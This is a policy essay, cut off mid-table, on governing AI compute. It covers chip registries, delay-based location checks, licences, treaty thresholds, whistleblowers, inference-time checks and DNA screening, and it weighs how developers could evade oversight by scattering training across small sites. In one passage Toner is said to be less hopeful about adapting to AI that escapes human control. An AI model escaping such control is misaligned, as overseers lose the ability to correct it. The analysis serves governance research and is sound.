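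It's also harder to tell forbidden AI work from permitted work. A Bitcoin mining machine can do almost nothing but mine, so Chinese inspectors who found one knew what it was for. They had more trouble with data centres that did several kinds of work. The Block's *China's Inner Mongolia hires contractor to search for illegal crypto mining* reports that the region sought help telling mining apart from other cloud computing. An inspector looking for an illegal training run would have to work out what the chips were computing, because the same chips are used to run chatbots and recommend advertisements.

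Finally, the authorities may be able to tolerate less evasion with AI. China's ban on Bitcoin mining could save a great deal of electricity even if some miners ignored it, and record companies could prosper while a minority of listeners still copied songs. Hashrate Index still places 12 per cent of Bitcoin mining in China. If an AI ban left the same share of the world's AI compute running, nearly 5 million H100-equivalents would remain in use, based on the extrapolated total for September 2026. An organisation that controlled all of them could carry out more than 30 training runs the size of Grok 4's at the same time. That much evasion would defeat a rule meant to prevent even one dangerous model, though a rule meant to limit the total amount of AI activity could still work.

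## How could authorities track chips outside known buildings?

Chinese investigators traced hidden Bitcoin miners through power companies and mining pools. An AI training run spread across many sites may leave fewer clues. Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) modelled the problem in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, published in May 2026. In the model, a developer could complete a training run above the EU threshold using sites too small to fall under any proposed registration rule, at about three times the cost of using a single site.

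This result relies on extrapolating far beyond published experiments. The main efficiency estimates come from tests on models with at most 16 billion parameters, using at most 16 copies. Rahman applies them to models 10 to 300 times larger, with up to 250 times as many copies. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the exact figures very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP.

The FLOP total also overstates how good the model would be. Rahman estimates that the cheapest scattered run at the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP would produce a model only as good as an efficient ordinary run could produce with 6.4 × 10^24. At California's threshold of 10^26, the scattered run would need $3.8 billion of hardware to match an ordinary run of about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the total. Rahman thinks this measure is somewhat harsh, because developers often choose smaller models to make them cheaper to run. Still,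 it suggests that developers could use scattered hardware to evade a FLOP threshold more easily than to train a leading model.

The model also allows a run to last two years, assuming a treaty has slowed everyone else down. Without a treaty, Rahman puts the sensible limit at about four and a half months, because a run started later on newer chips would overtake a longer one.

### Which countermeasures might work

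Rahman rated how well six countermeasures would work if governments put them in place. "Burden" means the downsides for people who aren't training anything in secret.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location verification | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
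| Memory threshold of 1,280 GB | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Bandwidth caps | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

Bandwidth caps would hinder a private group because its machines have to exchange updates. By Rahman's figures, cutting every site's connection from 100 to 10 megabits a second would make a training run at the EU threshold about 90 times more expensive. But the average American connection downloads at 310 megabits a second, so the cap would drastically slow the internet for everyone else. A group with millions of dollars of hardware could also pay for a faster connection. Caps probably rate low against states because a government could exempt its own sites.

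Traffic monitoring works poorly against both. Most internet traffic is encrypted, so a provider can see how much data a customer sends but not what it contains. Rahman estimates that a small training site would need less bandwidth than an average American home has, so the amount of data it sent wouldn't stand out.

### Registries and location checks

A chip registry records who owns each chip and where it is, and owners update it when they sell, move or scrap one. Training spread across many sites wastes some computing power, so it needs more chips and is harder to do without registered ones. To avoid the registry, a private group would have to smuggle or manufacture chips on a large scale. A government could do either more easily, which is probably why Rahman rates a registry lower against states.

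A registry is only as accurate as its owners' reports, unless somebody checks them. Location verification would allow some checking from a distance. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a version based on delay, which works roughly like this:

1. A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message.
2. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored in its hardware.
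3. The landmark checks the signature, which shows which chip replied, and measures how long the reply took.
4. The delay gives an upper limit on the distance between them.

The calculation is simple:

- Maximum distance = round-trip time ÷ 2 × signal speed

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip's reply to a message arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent an average of at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. A cautious authority could use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, which no signal can exceed. That would put the chip within 1,500 kilometres.

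Suppose a chip is registered in Singapore and a landmark server there gets a reply from it within 10 milliseconds. The chip can't be in mainland China, which is about 2,000 kilometres away at its nearest point, because a signal couldn't make the round trip in that time. It could still be in Malaysia or much of Indonesia. Using several landmarks can narrow the area, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains, because the chip has to be within range of all of them. That may be enough to identify the country, unless the chip is near a border, but not the specific building.

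Home connections make the result even less precise. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016) cites earlier measurements in which the outer part of the network, where customers connect, added about 5 milliseconds. If that figure is for the round trip, it adds 500 kilometres to the apparent distance. A data centre with a direct line to a large exchange should have less of this delay, so the method probably works best for chips in such data centres, which are already the easiest to find.

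A slow reply proves very little, because the chip may be far away or have a bad connection. A chip that is switched off doesn't reply at all. So a delay check can confirm that a registered chip is roughly where it should be, but it can't find a chip whose owner wants to hide it. Rahman points out that if many registered chips went silent at once, the authorities would at least know that something was wrong. Silence from private computers would be weaker evidence, because it would often mean only that the owner was on holiday.

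Avellar and Grunewald cite low cost estimates: under $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. A basic version has already worked on H100s. Avellar and Grunewald think governments could have such a system in about a year, whereas Scher and Thiergart earlier estimated two to four years and rated its precision as relatively low. Even a working system would miss chips stolen in transit, because a chip can't reply until someone has installed it and connected it to a network.

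### Licences and the chips already sold

An offline licence could stop a smuggled chip from working, which location verification doesn't do. The chip's licence would expire after a set time, and the chip would need a new one from the authority to keep operating. If a chip went missing, the authority could refuse to renew its licence without having to find it. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences for advanced chips.

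Rahman also describes a "fixed set" mechanism, which would allow fast communication only within an approved group of chips, and expects it to block scattered training. That seems doubtful, because DiLoCo and similar methods were designed to work without fast links between groups.

Licences and location checks would do little about chips that people already own. Rahman notes that manufacturers can't add these features to existing chips unless the chips already have suitable firmware, the basic software that controls the hardware. The H100 test suggests that some recent chips could take part in location checks after an update, but an owner with something to hide has no reason to install it.

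Even if every chip sold from 2027 onwards had a licence, the older chips would remain. If sales keep growing at their recent rate until then, those chips will be equivalent to roughly 50 million H100s, minus any that have worn out. One per cent of them could carry out three training runs the size of Grok 4's at the same time.

### A treaty that covers small sites

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments must find the old chips because the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, even if those chips are a shrinking share of the total. The group works at MIRI, like Rahman, and has drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead.

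The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Rahman describes the hardware rule as a requirement to register and monitor any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, but under the stricter version in the draft's summary, nobody could keep more than that outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to universities and fairly small companies. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips, at least at first.

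To find existing hardware, governments would combine sales records, compulsory reports, power monitoring, inspections, tips from insiders and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues don't think voluntary registration would be enough, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

They want such strict rules because they believe superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction. They acknowledge that governments currently lack the political will to sign the treaty. Someone who thought the danger remote would struggle to justify such a low limit.

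The limit of 16 H100s, roughly equal to 80 RTX 5090 gaming cards, might not stay low enough to serve its purpose. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. To cover the same abilities, the limit would have to fall to about 27 gaming cards after one year, nine after two years, three after three years and one after four years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they consider it morally undesirable even if it worked. They would therefore also restrict research into more efficient algorithms, which would intrude on science much more than a chip registry would.

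### Would a home node have to register?

Rahman found a gap in the treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents of computing power. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site can stay below the limit and still hold a large model. Rahman proposes adding a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s, and counting any site that exceeds either limit. Rahman estimates that this would raise the cost of a hidden training run at the EU threshold by about half, and that the developer would need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. The extra sites would also give whistleblowers and inspectors more chances to discover the project. Rahman rates the measure's effectiveness as medium against both states and private groups, since it makes evasion more expensive without preventing it.

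SPAN's nodes are a useful test of both limits, because they are lawful and each contains 16 GPUs:

| | SPAN's home node | Proposed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power (16-bit arithmetic) | About 8 H100-equivalents | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Total memory | 1,536 GB | 1,280 GB |
| High-bandwidth memory | None | 1,280 GB |

The node is at half the compute limit by Nvidia's specifications for 16-bit arithmetic. However, its GPUs also support 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 doesn't. If a regulator compared each chip in its fastest format, the node would be at the limit, with about 16 H100-equivalents.

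SPAN's node wouldn't have to register under Rahman's memory limit, which counts only high-bandwidth memory, the type that sits beside the processor in most data-centre AI chips. The node's GPUs use GDDR, the type found in gaming cards. Its total memory is 20 per cent above the limit, so a regulator could include it by counting GDDR. But then some film-rendering computers with GDDR, which Rahman gives as an example of equipment the rule would spare, might have to register too. In one passage Rahman gives the limit as 4,000 gigabytes, which the node wouldn't reach even if GDDR counted.

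The definition of a cluster matters more than any of this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts chips in many locations as one cluster if a single organisation controls them. By that definition, SPAN's planned 80,000 nodes would be a single cluster of about 640,000 H100-equivalents, far above the thousands of high-end chips that the paper counts as large-scale.

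Registering the whole network would mean listing 80,000 addresses and 1.28 million GPUs. SPAN could compile most of this list, because it knows where its nodes are and could record the serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study in which about 0.45 per cent of data-centre GPUs needed replacing each year. At that rate SPAN would report about 5,800 replacements a year, and perhaps more, because its equipment stands outdoors.

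A government would also want to check the list. Inspectors could visit a random sample of homes:

- Chance of finding a problem = 1 − (1 − share of homes with a problem)^number of visits

If chips were missing from 1 per cent of the homes, 300 visits would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one case. A government could manage that many. Inspectors would need consent or legal authority to go onto private property, though they wouldn't have to enter the houses.

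Registration would be much harder if 80,000 people each owned a node. Many owners might not know they had to register, and officials would struggle to tell those who forgot from those who were hiding a machine.

### Insiders and inspectors

Scattered hardware takes more people to buy, install and repair, and any of them might report it. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that somebody reports it is then about 10 per cent with 10 such people and 87 per cent with 200. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes highly against private groups, partly for this reason and partly because the programmes need no new technology. Rahman rates them low against states because insiders in another government's project are hard to reach.

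These programmes depend on people knowing what they are involved in. An electrician who installs a cabinet outside a house can't tell what its chips will compute. Volunteers in an open training project might know but see nothing wrong with it.

Rahman models the rewards on an American programme that pays people who report financial fraud 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would set up a similar programme for chip smuggling. The Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026), but the House must also approve it. The Act covers breaches of export rules, so Rahman suggests a parallel programme for unauthorised training runs.

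Challenge inspections are short-notice visits to places that inspectors suspect. Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia each agreed to allow up to 18 short-notice inspections of their nuclear sites a year. Evidence from one AI site could lead inspectors to others, but they need a reason to choose the first. A training run may also survive the loss of a single site, so Rahman recommends inspecting all the sites in a suspected network together. These limits apply to both states and private groups, which fits the medium rating for both.

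Smugglers can also deceive inspectors. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme involved showing inspectors fake servers with copied labels in place of real ones that had already left the country, according to Avellar and Grunewald, who recommend that inspectors check whether the equipment works.

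Avellar and Grunewald also propose that the US Commerce Department pick chips at random by serial number and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to deliver each one to a nearby American embassy or consulate. If a company had sent a tenth of its chips to another country, 30 requests would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Data centres already swap out faulty chips, so this wouldn't disrupt them much. In a network like SPAN's, though, a technician would have to drive to someone's house for each request.

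All these checks start from a list of chips or a suspected location. In Iraq, the International Atomic Energy Agency relied on inspecting declared sites and failed to detect a secret nuclear-weapons programme in the 1980s. After that failure, the agency began to use a wider range of information about each country's nuclear activities.

### Checks on cloud customers

A developer that rents its chips can be hard to identify even when the authorities know where every chip is. Banks use "know your customer" checks for a similar problem, and exporters of AI chips already carry out some of these checks. Avellar and Grunewald want exporters to search company records more thoroughly for hidden links to restricted organisations. They rate this as only moderately effective, partly because it happens before a sale and can't show what the buyer does later.

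Another proposal is to audit how much computing power cloud companies supply to each customer. An auditor with access to several companies' records might notice a developer that had split a large training run between them. For this to work, the companies would have to identify each customer in the same way, even when it used different subsidiaries.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, but it doesn't appear to have finalised that rule. According to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, a narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for some chip shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. A data centre may also need a licence to start serving such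 a customer with chips it already has. Operators can't comply unless they know where their customers are headquartered.

The House has also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which Kasanmascheff still described as a House-passed bill in late 2026. It would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote use of controlled chips when that use could seriously threaten American security or foreign policy. The requirement would apply wherever the chips were, including in scattered hardware, but the department would still depend on the operator to report who was using them.

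### What American law requires and what Nvidia supplies

The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for exported advanced chips. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed that year's bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

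The committee's version of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that this mechanism could be site audits instead of location checks. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, also objects that the text calls the audits "periodic", because owners who know when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand. The wording doesn't rule out surprise visits, however.

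The Act is aimed at smuggling, so it wouldn't cover chips that stay in the United States, including those in SPAN's nodes, American gaming computers and most of the largest data centres. Authorities would need other powers to find scattered chips within the country.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia didn't confirm his account.

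On 30 November Nvidia announced that some AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for checking which chips a customer has and where they are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the Commerce Department will be able to audit the results and that Nvidia will check sites after delivery. Nvidia introduced the software in 2025 as an optional tool, and it covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia had shipped about 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips by October 2025, so the software covers less than 2 per cent of them if the number of GPUs covered is close to 100,000.

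### How small a site should authorities monitor?

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification for an international AI agreement. Three use technology: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think each layer could eventually verify compliance on its own, but the technical ones need much more research before they could withstand a determined state.

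Baker and colleagues limit all this to large-scale compute, meaning thousands of high-end chips in use for several months. This can include training spread across many places. They chose the limit because checking smaller amounts would mean intruding on less powerful clusters and even consumer hardware. It would also require more precise methods, since a small violation can fall within the margin of error. They acknowledge that a leading model might be dangerous even when run on a small scale.

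The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, argues that delay-based location checks protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. That is plausible for a data centre, whose address is often already public, but less convincing for a home. The delay wouldn't identify the house, but the reply would come from a network address, and record companies have used such addresses to find file-sharers' names. Regular checks could also reveal when a household's computer was switched on. An authority could delete the addresses and keep only the country, but people would have to trust it to do so.

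The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that compulsory location features could also introduce security weaknesses. Licences seem a greater security risk than location checks, because an attacker who took over the licensing system might be able to switch off chips in hospitals and banks. A government could misuse the same power against its critics. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which would reduce both risks but slow the response to a real emergency.

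For a company with thousands of chips, a registry and occasional inspections seem a modest burden. The case for applying them to private computers is much weaker. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents would exempt anyone with fewer than about 80 top gaming cards. A lower limit would cover more people who use their chips for games, films or research, and each additional hidden site officials found would contribute less to a secret training run.

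## What can be regulated if the hardware cannot be tracked?

A few gaming cards can run a capable open-weight model while staying well below any proposed registration threshold. Some owners reveal such machines by accident. *Silent Brothers*, by the security researchers at SentinelLABS, describes their 293-day search of the internet with the scanning company Censys. The search found 175,108 publicly reachable machines running Ollama, a program for using open-weight models on one's own hardware. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but the owner can open it to the internet by changing one setting. The Hacker News (2026) reported that just over 30 per cent of the machines were in China.

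The total may be too high because more than a third of the machines appeared only once, and home internet addresses can change, so the search may have counted some computers twice. About 23,000 machines that appeared more consistently produced most of the activity. SentinelLABS also describes nearly a fifth of the machines as anonymous because its data didn't show what type of network they were on, which could be a gap in a database. Data that places a machine on a home broadband network still doesn't show whose home it is.

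Two invented cases help test the alternatives to tracking hardware. In one, a letting agency with 30 staff runs an open-weight model on an office computer to answer tenants' questions. Someone changes an Ollama setting so that colleagues can use the model from home, which also lets strangers use it. In the other, a group that wants to cause mass harm owns 80 gaming cards, about as many as a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would allow. It runs a downloaded model offline.

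### Who else could a rule bind?

A developer has the most control over a model before publishing it. The developer chooses the training data, tests the result and decides whether to release the parameters. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can also monitor how people use it. Once the parameters are public, the developer can't see how people use their copies, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Rules for developers therefore have to apply mostly before release, for example by requiring tests for dangerous abilities.

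Such rules could affect many machines through a few companies. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 were the three most common model families in the SentinelLABS search by every measure used. In what SentinelLABS calls a "governance inversion", thousands of scattered operators are responsible for the machines but depend on a handful of laboratories for the models. Kryś and colleagues note that decentralised training could become more important if the usual publishers stopped releasing parameters. A regulator might then have no company to approach.

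The operator of a website that hosts a model's parameters can see who uploaded the file and which network addresses downloaded it, but not what people do with it afterwards. A rule could require the operator to display warnings, check users' identities or remove a dangerous model. Removal has to be fast, because it doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded. At the average American download speed of 310 megabits a second, a 16-gigabyte model that fits on a gaming card takes about seven minutes to download.

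A routing service chooses which machine answers each customer's request, as SPAN's software would do for its cabinets on houses. The company running the service knows who its customers are, how much they use and which machines serve them, and it may be able to read their requests. Routing services are more useful to regulators when hardware is scattered, because thousands of machines may depend on one company.

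Such an intermediary can also add checks to another company's model. According to Ansari, Google screens images sent to Anthropic's models on its cloud for child sexual abuse material, in addition to Anthropic's own filters. It also keeps certain advanced models' prompts and answers for 60 days, regardless of the developer's policy. A peer-to-peer network has no such intermediary. If it splits a request among machines in several countries, each machine may handle only a fragment.

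A bank or card company can see who pays whom and how much, but not what an AI model produced. It could stop serving a marketplace that broke the rules, even if the marketplace's hardware was spread across thousands of hosts. Goldsmith and Wu described this kind of pressure on intermediaries. Ansari considers financial monitoring the closest precedent for supervising AI use, because banks already check customers and report suspicious payments. But governments took about 30 years to build that system, and they still need one another's help to follow money across borders. Cryptocurrency can bypass the banks, and people who run models on their own hardware don't pay anyone for each use.

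A business that uses AI knows what the system is for and can see how it affects customers. Dispersed hardware makes little difference to regulating such a business, because a hospital or lender has an address and staff wherever its computing takes place. A Canadian tribunal didn't need to know which computer had run Air Canada's website chatbot when it ordered the airline in 2024 to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about a discounted fare.

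However, small firms may not understand the risks. Nearly half the machines in the SentinelLABS search advertised models that could use tools, for example to run code or operate other software. A stranger who found one might be able to do much more than generate text.

Criminal law applies to the person who uses a model to commit fraud or attack a computer system. Police usually learn of the crime afterwards and then have to connect it to a suspect. A commercial provider may have useful records, such as the abuse-monitoring logs that OpenAI keeps for 30 days by default, but there may be none on a private machine. A criminal can also take over an exposed machine on a home network and make an attack appear to come from that household.

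### Checks while a model is running

Inference-time governance means monitoring or limiting a model as people use it. Ansari rated the readiness of twenty such checks. Fifteen already have a commercial version of the underlying technology, two need about two or three more years, two need five to ten years of research, and one is speculative. These ratings are largely one person's judgements. A second rater assessed seven of the checks, agreed on five and was one step more cautious about the other two.

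The ratings cover only large commercial providers. The last column of this table is an inference from how each check works.

| Check | On a provider's servers | On a user's own machine |
|---|---|---|
| Counting requests and computation | In use | Possible, but the owner controls the records |
| Identifying, limiting or suspending customers | In use | No provider to do it |
| Filtering requests and answers | In use | Works until the owner removes the filter |
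| Restricting what an agent can do | In use | Works until the owner lifts the restriction |
| Proof from secure hardware of which model ran | Two to three years away | Possible on suitable chips if the owner cooperates |
| Mathematical proof of which model gave an answer | Research stage | Research stage |
| Energy use per request as a regulatory check | Speculative | Speculative |

The mathematical proofs would let a company show that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the model or the user's question. Researchers have demonstrated them on small models, but for leading models they take far too much computation to be practical. Energy monitoring is the most theoretical of these methods. Data centres have power meters, but none of the four large providers in Ansari's review reports the energy used for each request.

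Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon already count requests for billing, but a regulator would also need evidence that the companies hadn't altered the figures. Ansari judged thirteen of the twenty checks adequate against a user with few resources, but only three against a user with the resources of a state, and none against a state that ran the models itself. Ansari still gave limits on the number of requests partial credit in the last case, which seems generous because a provider can't limit requests to machines it doesn't run.

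For models on private machines, Ansari falls back on controls built into the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an earlier paper by Ansari, cites an estimate that on-chip meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Like chip licences, meters would have little effect on chips already sold.

Checking individual requests also affects many more people than checking training runs. Ansari compares the legal questions to those raised by communications surveillance. A regulator could limit the intrusion by collecting only each customer's total use, but those totals wouldn't show whether a customer was writing advertisements or planning an attack.

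### Mueller's case for regulating applications

Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project at Georgia Tech, favours rules for particular applications over rules for AI as a whole. He doubts that AI is a separate technology that needs its own system of governance, and he titled a 2025 article in *Telecommunications Policy* *It's Just Distributed Computing*. The Internet Governance Project's *AI Governance Workshop Summary* (2024) reports his argument that AI is an application of machine learning made possible by a wider digital system of devices, networks, data and software. On this view, its policy problems go back 30 years, to when the internet connected the world's computers.

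Part of the argument is about enforcement. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI development. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) responded with a passage that the project had earlier published in *Telecommunications Policy*. It argues that a pause would fail for several connected reasons:

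- Every government and computing company would have to take part.
- Rival states wouldn't trust one another to stop, or let one another inspect their most advanced technology.
- Each state and company would have a strong incentive to cheat.
- Nobody could force a powerful state to comply, even if others caught it cheating.

The passage adds that an effective pause would involve surveillance and control of computing worldwide. The project welcomes research into verification but considers it the easier part. When it earlier promoted a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks, it found that the hard part was getting rival states to commit.

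This argument is stronger against a global pause than against narrower rules. The EU can regulate a company that offers models in Europe without controlling computers elsewhere. The largest training runs are also easier to distinguish from ordinary computing than Mueller's description suggests, because they need thousands of specialised chips. Dispersal makes Mueller's case more persuasive, though, because if dangerous models can run on a few gaming cards, controlling them starts to look like controlling personal computers.

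People who expect catastrophic misuse make a serious argument that rules for particular applications would do little to prevent it. Helen Toner sets out their reasoning in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* and agrees with most of it. Advanced AI could make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or release a new biological weapon. Some people would try, existing defences can't reliably stop them, and one success could kill thousands or even millions. A terrorist would ignore the rules, and punishment afterwards couldn't undo the attack.

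Toner cites Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who conclude that governments must keep dangerous models away from such people. The three propose tracking advanced chips, securing models' parameters and building safeguards into the models.

In *The Myth of AGI*, Mueller argues that three related fallacies underlie catastrophe scenarios involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks. But the misuse argument requires only a sufficiently useful tool and someone who wants to cause harm, not AGI. To answer it, Mueller would have to show that AI gives attackers little extra help or that society can stop them in some other way.

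### Using the time before an ability spreads

Toner takes the danger seriously but thinks a long-term attempt to deny access would be ineffective and harmful to freedom, mainly because the cost of reproducing any given ability keeps falling. She argues that if nuclear weapons needed less and less uranium, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

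Toner's alternative is to use what she calls the "adaptation buffer", the time between defenders learning that an ability is coming and the ability becoming widely available:

- Time to prepare = date of wide availability − date when defenders can clearly foresee the ability

Suppose tests give three months' warning before a leading model gains a dangerous ability, and a model that runs on a gaming card gains it nine months after the leading model does. Defenders would have a year to prepare before the ability reached consumer hardware. Earlier warning or later publication of the parameters would give them longer. Toner therefore supports trials that measure how much AI helps people make biological weapons, and favours keeping the most advanced models private for a time.

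A year may be too short, because a hospital or power company can take longer than that to replace its computer systems. Toner acknowledges that several threats could arrive at once, or that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation more dangerous. She also limits the argument to misuse by people and is less hopeful about adapting to AI that escapes human control.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling which models exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that society should therefore also reduce the harm that a given ability can do once it has spread.

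Computer security offers some encouragement. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan describe how software companies responded to internet worms by paying people to report flaws, testing programs automatically and improving how they distributed fixes. Tools that find flaws on a scale no person could match have been freely available for years. Defenders often gained more from these tools than attackers did because they had better access to their own systems.

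Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that this transition was painful and that teenagers could at times bring down major websites. Schools, hospitals and small government agencies are still poorly defended, and a fix doesn't protect a computer until somebody installs it. Kapoor and Narayanan also call the American government's investment in such defences underwhelming. Adaptation needs money and cooperation from many organisations, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies by order.

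### Screening DNA orders

DNA screening shows how adaptation can work regardless of where a model runs. Many laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies. Before making it, a careful supplier compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and verifies the customer's identity. A person who used AI to design a pathogen would still have to obtain the DNA, so a supplier could refuse the order without knowing that AI was involved.

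Some suppliers have screened orders voluntarily since 2009. President Biden's 2023 AI order led to rules under which federally funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a replacement.

Voluntary screening has left large gaps. In a 2023 test by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. The researchers had permission for the test, but it suggests that a determined buyer could have evaded screening at most of the suppliers.

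A more successful example of what Toner recommends began when a team led by Microsoft researchers found that AI could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. The team warned DNA suppliers privately and worked with them on a fix before publishing the finding in *Science* in October 2025. The updated software caught about 97 per cent of the redesigned toxins most likely to work. The fix doesn't help at suppliers that don't use the software, and buyers could eventually bypass suppliers altogether with machines that make DNA in their own laboratories.

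### The letting agency and the hidden group

| Option | Letting agency | Group with 80 gaming cards |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on developers | Can make the model safer before release | Can keep a dangerous model from being published, but can't recall it |
| Duties on model hosts | Warnings and safer versions | Little effect after one download |
| Duties on routing services | Only if the agency stops using its own machine | None while it uses its own machines |
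| Pressure on payment providers | Little effect | May reveal purchases, but not use |
| Liability for businesses | Strong reason to take care | None |
| Criminal law | Mostly relevant to strangers who misuse the machine | May work if police discover the plan |
| Checks during use | Work if the agency keeps them switched on | The group can remove them |
| Adaptation | Limits damage from mistakes and intruders | Can block the attack itself |

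The agency is easier to influence because it wants to stay in business. Tenants could sue if the model revealed their records, and an insurer could require a password. A regulator could also approach the software's maker, an option the table does not cover. If Ollama blocked outside connections until the owner set a password, careless users would be safer without anyone finding their machines. A determined group could still use different software or change the code.

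Most of these options work only if the group needs something from another company. At six long conversations per card, the group's 80 cards could run about 480 agents at once. To run many thousands, it would need far more cards or rented computing power, and a seller or cloud provider might notice. If the group needs only one good answer, its own machines are enough. Defenders would then have to stop it when it orders DNA or tries to break into a computer network.

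## Who gains and who loses from widely spread compute?

A letting agency that runs a model on its own office computer uses the AI, owns the chips and decides what they do. In most arrangements these roles belong to different people:

| | Uses AI | Owns the chips | Decides what they run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude subscriber | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic, which leases Colossus 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
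| Household with a SPAN node | Not through the node | No | No |
| Gamer who rents out a card | Not during the rental | Yes | Only by ending the rental |
| Letting agency with its own computer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The household is the oddest case, because it lives beside 16 powerful GPUs but has no more say over them than a stranger does. The operator owns the hardware, according to OhmyNews' *우리 집이 AI 공장이 된다*, a Korean article about the project. SPAN's software assigns jobs to nodes, as Rao and Lander explain. SPAN promises households control over their home energy use, but not over the chips.

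The household's share of the money is also small. Suppose it would otherwise pay $220 a month for electricity and internet access, so SPAN's $150 fee saves it $70. If SPAN rented out half of the node's GPU-hours at, say, $1 each, it would take in about $5,800 a month. SPAN has to pay for the chips, power and repairs out of that, while the household invests nothing, so the split may still be reasonable. But if SPAN went out of business, the household would go back to paying full price and might have to get a cabinet removed from its wall. OhmyNews says it is still unclear who would be liable for a breakdown, a cyberattack or a data leak.

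### Compute North and Compute South

Countries can also host chips without controlling them. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) was the first map of where customers could rent AI chips from large cloud companies. It covers every cloud region, a cluster of linked data centres in one area, that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent offered in October 2023, and records which of Nvidia's main AI chips each region had.

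They found 187 regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries had GPUs. They grouped countries by the best chip on offer:

| Group | Countries | Best chip available |
|---|---|---|
| Compute North | 17, including the United States, China, Japan and India | A100 (2020) or H100, suitable for training |
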